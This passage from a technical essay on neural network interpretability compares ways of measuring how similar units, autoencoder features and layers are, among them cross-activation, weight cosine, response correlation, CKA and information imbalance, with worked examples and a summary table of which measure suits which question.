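This equals c when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is not the case in photographs. Suppose one input measures snow and the other measures fur, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the collection contains many photographs of huskies. A unit with weights (1, 0) responds only to snow, and one with weights (0, 1) only to fur. The image optimised for the snow unit contains no fur, so the cross-activation is 0, even though the two units' responses to the photographs have a correlation of 0.9.

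Conversely, units with similar weights can have weakly correlated responses. Weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but if the two inputs have a correlation of −0.9, the units' responses have a correlation of only 0.22.

The zero cross-activation between snow and fur depends on the fixed-length constraint, which allows the optimiser to add snow without fur. If the image must instead have at least a given probability density under a Gaussian model of the photographs, the optimised image is proportional to Σw_i. For the snow unit this is (1, 0.9), and the normalised cross-activation is 0.9. With this constraint, cross-activation equals response correlation for every pair of linear units. A more realistic image prior therefore improves the pictures but also moves the measure away from weight similarity and towards correlation.

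### Weight similarity in deep networks

In a deep network, a unit's immediate inputs are the channels of the previous layer. Suppose two of these channels respond identically to every image. Unit A takes input only from the first channel and unit B only from the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The units compute the same function, so their response correlation is 1 and their Extreme-Activation distance is 0, but their weight similarity is 0. The weights are the same as in the snow and fur example, where the optimiser could change one input without the other. It cannot do so here, because both channels depend on the same pixels and respond to them identically.

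Weight similarity also depends on the scale of each channel, which is partly arbitrary. For example, two units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on a pair of ReLU channels have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first channel's output by 10 and dividing the weights on it by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the two units' weights become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) and their cosine falls to −0.98. Scaling the channel by the same factor in the other direction gives weights of (10, 1) and (10, −1) and a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its channel over a set of photographs removes this dependence on scale, but doesn't solve the problem of duplicate channels.

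For reasons like these, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a neuron by its activations over a set of inputs instead of by its weights. This description also takes into account which images occur.

Weight similarity is also limited to comparing units that receive the same inputs. Units in different layers have weights on different channels. Two networks with the same architecture have weight vectors of the same size, but the order of channels is arbitrary, so channel 5 in one has no particular relation to channel 5 in the other.

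So far "weights" has meant incoming weights, which determine how the network computes a unit's activation. Outgoing weights determine how the next layer uses that activation. Suppose one unit detects dog heads facing left and another detects dog heads facing right. Their incoming weights may differ greatly. But if both feed a later unit for dog heads in general, their outgoing weights may be nearly the same, and cross-activation would not detect this similarity.

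### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders make the difference between incoming and outgoing weights more visible, because each of their features has both. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a simple vision example. A classifier that recognises families of aircraft produces 768 numbers at each of 49 positions in an image. The autoencoder turns each set of 768 numbers, x, into 8,192 feature activations, z, and then reconstructs x from them:

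z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training penalises the reconstruction error and the average size of z, so most features should be inactive for any one input. A feature's row of W_enc is its encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. Its column of W_dec is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. The split into features is not perfect. For example, one of Sharma's features responds mainly to the housings under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, but also to various parts of the fuselage.

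Cross-activation can give a different result from the cosine between decoder directions, a common measure of similarity, because an optimised image depends on the encoder. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. To detect the first feature without interference from the second, its encoder vector must be perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6), so it points along (0.6, −0.8). By the same reasoning, the second encoder vector points along (0, 1), and the cosine between the encoder vectors is −0.8. An image that moved the layer's activations along (0.6, −0.8) would excite the first feature and leave the second at zero after the ReLU. The features would therefore look unrelated by cross-activation, despite their similar decoder directions.

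Real autoencoders show a milder form of this effect. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies text embeddings, reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, compared with 0.6 in the example above. The two vectors tended to differ more for features that had a close neighbour. The choice of vector therefore matters most for pairs with similar decoder directions.

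Co-activation, the extent to which two features are active on the same inputs, can differ from both cross-activation and the similarity of the features' directions. Features for two similar dog breeds might have similar directions because later layers treat the breeds alike, yet rarely be active together. Features for snow and sledges might often be active together even though their directions are perpendicular.

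A feature can also have the right direction yet almost never be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this in autoencoders that keep only the largest few activations for each input. Training can place a decoder direction exactly where it is useful for reconstruction, but other features nearly always have higher activations and are kept instead. A high cosine similarity with a known direction therefore doesn't establish that the feature detects anything.

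The features also depend on the training run. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer share its coordinates, so their decoder directions can be compared by cosine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for three training runs on a vision model, each with 6,144 active features. In the standard setting, the median cosine between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.40, and only 29% of features had a match above 0.7. In language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that agreement rose with longer training and fell as the number of features increased. Anyone mapping autoencoder features should therefore repeat the map with a second training run before interpreting its clusters.

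Cross-activation works for these features without modification. The program passes an image through the network and the encoder, and treats each entry of z as a unit. Gorton has already made optimised images for autoencoder features in InceptionV1, which is the most demanding step. Cross-activation and the decoder cosine are probably not good substitutes for each other.

### Response correlation

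Response correlation compares two units by their activations on a set of photographs. It standardises each unit's activations, then averages the product of the two units' values across the photographs. It uses every response, including the middling and suppressed ones that optimised images leave out, and it avoids optimisation artefacts. However, the result depends on the photographs as well as the units.

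Suppose 100 photographs in a collection of 1,000 show snow, 100 show dogs, and 80 show both. A perfect snow detector and a perfect dog detector, each giving 1 or 0, have a response correlation of 0.78. The same two detectors have a correlation of 0 on another collection of 1,000 photographs with the same numbers of snow and dog pictures but only 10 that show both.

If the dataset has labels, one can check directly by recomputing the correlation using only photographs without snow and seeing whether the dog unit still varies with the supposed snow unit. Without labels, low cross-activation between two highly correlated units is a rougher sign that their features merely occur together.

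Comparing rare features by correlation requires a large image collection. If a feature appears in one photograph in 10,000, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images contain about five examples, so the correlation between two detectors for that feature depends heavily on how they respond to images without it. Cross-activation avoids this problem because it uses images optimised to activate each feature.

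### Matching units between networks

Unlike weight similarity, response correlation can compare units in different networks, as long as both receive the same images. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used it to ask whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same units. They trained four versions of AlexNet on ImageNet, each with about 58.7% accuracy, and recorded every unit's activations over the validation set. For each unit in one network, they found the most highly correlated unit in the same layer of another.

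Some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others had none. The share of units without a match above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, gave much the same matches.

A unit may lack a single counterpart in another network because that network spreads the same feature over several units. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit's activation from a weighted sum of activations in the other network, with a penalty that set most weights to zero. Good predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the three deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

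They also compared two ways of assigning matches. One allows several units to share a counterpart, and the other requires a different counterpart for each. The second can produce meaningless pairs. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated unit. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* also uses one-to-one assignment, based on a table of penalties for matching each possible pair. Whatever measure is used to fill such a table, it makes sense to report how good each match is as well as which units were paired.

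Wang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2018. They looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reconstruct each other's activations to within a chosen error. In most convolutional layers, very few neurons belonged to any such group, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the output sometimes matched well as a whole, but small groups of neurons within them rarely did.

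Part of the difference comes from how strict the two tests are. A counterpart with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of a unit's variance, so reconstructing the centred unit from that counterpart alone leaves an error of 87% of the unit's length. Reducing the error to 50% would require a correlation of 0.87. Many of the matches above 0.5 would therefore fail a moderately strict reconstruction test.

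Later work supports a position between these two. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) measured how well the units of two networks match while gradually rotating one network's layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of the layer's units. Rotation would make no difference if individual units were arbitrary. The results indicate that networks with different starting weights converge on similar, though not identical, units. This also held between different architectures and between networks trained on different datasets.

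*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended correlation matching to very different vision models, including image generators. It compares activations at every position in every image and keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best match. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied this method to vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about three to five times as many matched neurons, and the matched share would be about a third to a half as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

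Matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while unmatched neurons remained less selective. This suggests that comparing single units, by cross-activation or otherwise, is most meaningful for a group that makes up a shrinking share of the network. The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2015, because two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours without meeting any minimum correlation.

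*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the choice of measure may matter less than it seems. It claims that a sufficiently hard task has so few minimal solutions that networks which perform it well must also have matching individual units. Strict and loose measures would then give the same result. The falling share of matched neurons suggests that current vision models are not close to this situation, so the choice still matters in practice.

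### Comparing whole layers

Representation similarity ignores individual units and asks whether two layers arrange the same images in the same way. The most common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X contain one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y contain the other layer's activations for the same images. After subtracting each column's mean,

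CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number results from building a table of similarities between all pairs of images in each layer, then comparing the two tables. The value runs from 0 to 1.

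Rotating a layer leaves the similarities between images unchanged but can completely change the similarities between units. If Q is a rotation and Y = XQ, the CKA between X and Y is exactly 1. Suppose two linear units have unit-length weights with a cosine of 0.6, which gives a pairwise distance of 0.243. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The new units have perpendicular weights, so their distance is 0.707. Cross-activation therefore shows a close pair becoming unrelated, a change that CKA does not detect.

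CKA ignores rotations by design. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units, and they point out that in simple cases rotating the inputs has no effect on how training proceeds. They rejected measures that ignore every reversible linear change, because such a measure gives the same score to any two full-rank layers when there are at least as many units as images. In their tests, CKA identified corresponding layers in networks with different starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

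This result is compatible with the poor matches that Wang and colleagues found. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and these tend to be similar across networks. Two networks can share a few of these directions and still differ in most of their units.

In extreme cases, a single direction can determine the CKA score. In the vision model that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined, one direction accounted for 96% of the variance in the activations. If two layers shared only a direction of that size and were otherwise uncorrelated, their CKA would still be above 0.99. Individual units barely affect the score. If two layers have the same 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, replacing one unit in the second layer with an unrelated one lowers the CKA only to 0.998. A text detector that exists in only one of the networks could therefore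 easily go unnoticed.

CKA also depends on the number of images. For two layers of independent random noise with 2,048 units each, the expected CKA is roughly 2,048/(n + 2,048), where n is the number of images. That gives about 0.8 with 512 images and 0.04 with 50,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and a corrected estimate is especially important when there are fewer images than units.

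CKA remains one of the most widely used measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). But in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey more than 50 measures and find no measure that is generally best across existing tests. Different measures can give materially different results for the same two networks. They also warn that changing the activations for a single image can strongly affect CKA. They mainly advise deciding first which changes to a layer should not matter, then choosing a measure that ignores exactly those changes. By that rule, CKA suits questions about a layer's overall geometry but is a poor choice for questions about its units.

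CKA is symmetric, so it cannot show that one layer contains information another lacks. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) instead uses information imbalance. For each image, this measure finds the nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up that neighbour's rank in layer B. The average rank, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of images, is near 0 if A predicts B's neighbours well and near 1 if it doesn't predict them at all. With 10,000 images, a value of 0.5 means an average rank of 2,500.

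Mahaut and Baroni compared two classifiers (ConvNeXt and ViT) with DINOv2, which learned without labels, and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel. Layers at similar relative depths were usually the most alike, but large differences remained. An early layer of iGPT predicted one of DINOv2's last layers very poorly, with a value of 0.92 (higher is worse), while a late layer of DINOv2 predicted iGPT's layers at 0.6 or lower. The two classifiers lost much of their information about colour, edges and texture in their late layers, while DINOv2 and iGPT kept more of it. Layer comparisons can reveal such differences, and unit-level measures could then help find which units carry the extra information.

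### Showing one network's optimised images to another

Cross-activation could also compare units in different networks. A researcher would optimise images for unit i in network A and unit j in network B, then record both units' activations on both sets. These four numbers form two rows as before, so the same distance formula applies. Both networks must receive the same pictures, with each network's usual resizing and colour scaling applied.

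Cross-activation tests whether the images that most excite one unit also excite the other. Unlike correlation, it can show that one unit is more general than the other, for example when one detects dogs and the other detects only huskies.

A strong response in both directions would be fairly good evidence of a shared feature, because an artefact that excites only one network would not produce it. A weak response is harder to interpret, because the units may detect different things or the image may depend on fine patterns that only the first network responds to.

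Networks can also share artefacts. In Klabunde and colleagues' survey, the measures closest to cross-activation use adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. One measure makes such images for each of two networks and counts how often they mislead the other. Another, ModelDiff, compares how much the same altered images change each network's output. Both work because alterations made for one network often affect a similar one. An optimised image could transfer for the same reason, even if the two units share no feature that a person would recognise.

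Two controls would make the test easier to trust, though neither is established practice. The first compares a network with a copy whose channels have been reordered, with the next layer's weights reordered to match. The method should recover the new order exactly. The second compares the network with a copy that has one layer rotated. The rotated layer's CKA with the original would be 1, but many units should no longer have a clear counterpart.

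Using images that were not optimised for either network avoids network-specific artefacts. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small curve-detecting network by hand and compared its units with the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by showing both the same synthetic curves. The hand-built units responded approximately like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This comparison is more complete than one based on a few optimised images, but it requires already knowing what the units detect.

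### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Data needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two units respond strongly to the same features? | Cross-activation on optimised images | None for the images; some photographs to standardise activations | Artefacts, and features the images leave out |
| Do two units respond alike to ordinary photographs? | Response correlation | A large, representative set of photographs | Features that merely occur together |
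| Does the network compute two units in the same way? | Cosine of incoming weights | None, or photographs to correct for channel scale | Duplicate channels make identical units look unrelated |
| Does the next layer use two units in the same way? | Cosine of outgoing weights | None | Ignores when each unit is active and what happens in later layers |
| Do two autoencoder features have similar effects on the reconstruction? | Cosine of decoder directions | Activations to train the autoencoder | Features with similar directions may respond to different images |
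| Do two networks contain the same unit? | Response correlation in both directions, then an exchange of optimised images | The same photographs for both networks | One network may spread the feature over several units |
| Do two layers arrange images in the same way? | CKA, corrected for bias | Preferably more images than units | A few large directions can hide differences between units |
| Does one layer contain information that another lacks? | Information imbalance | Thousands of images | Considers only nearest neighbours and doesn't identify units |
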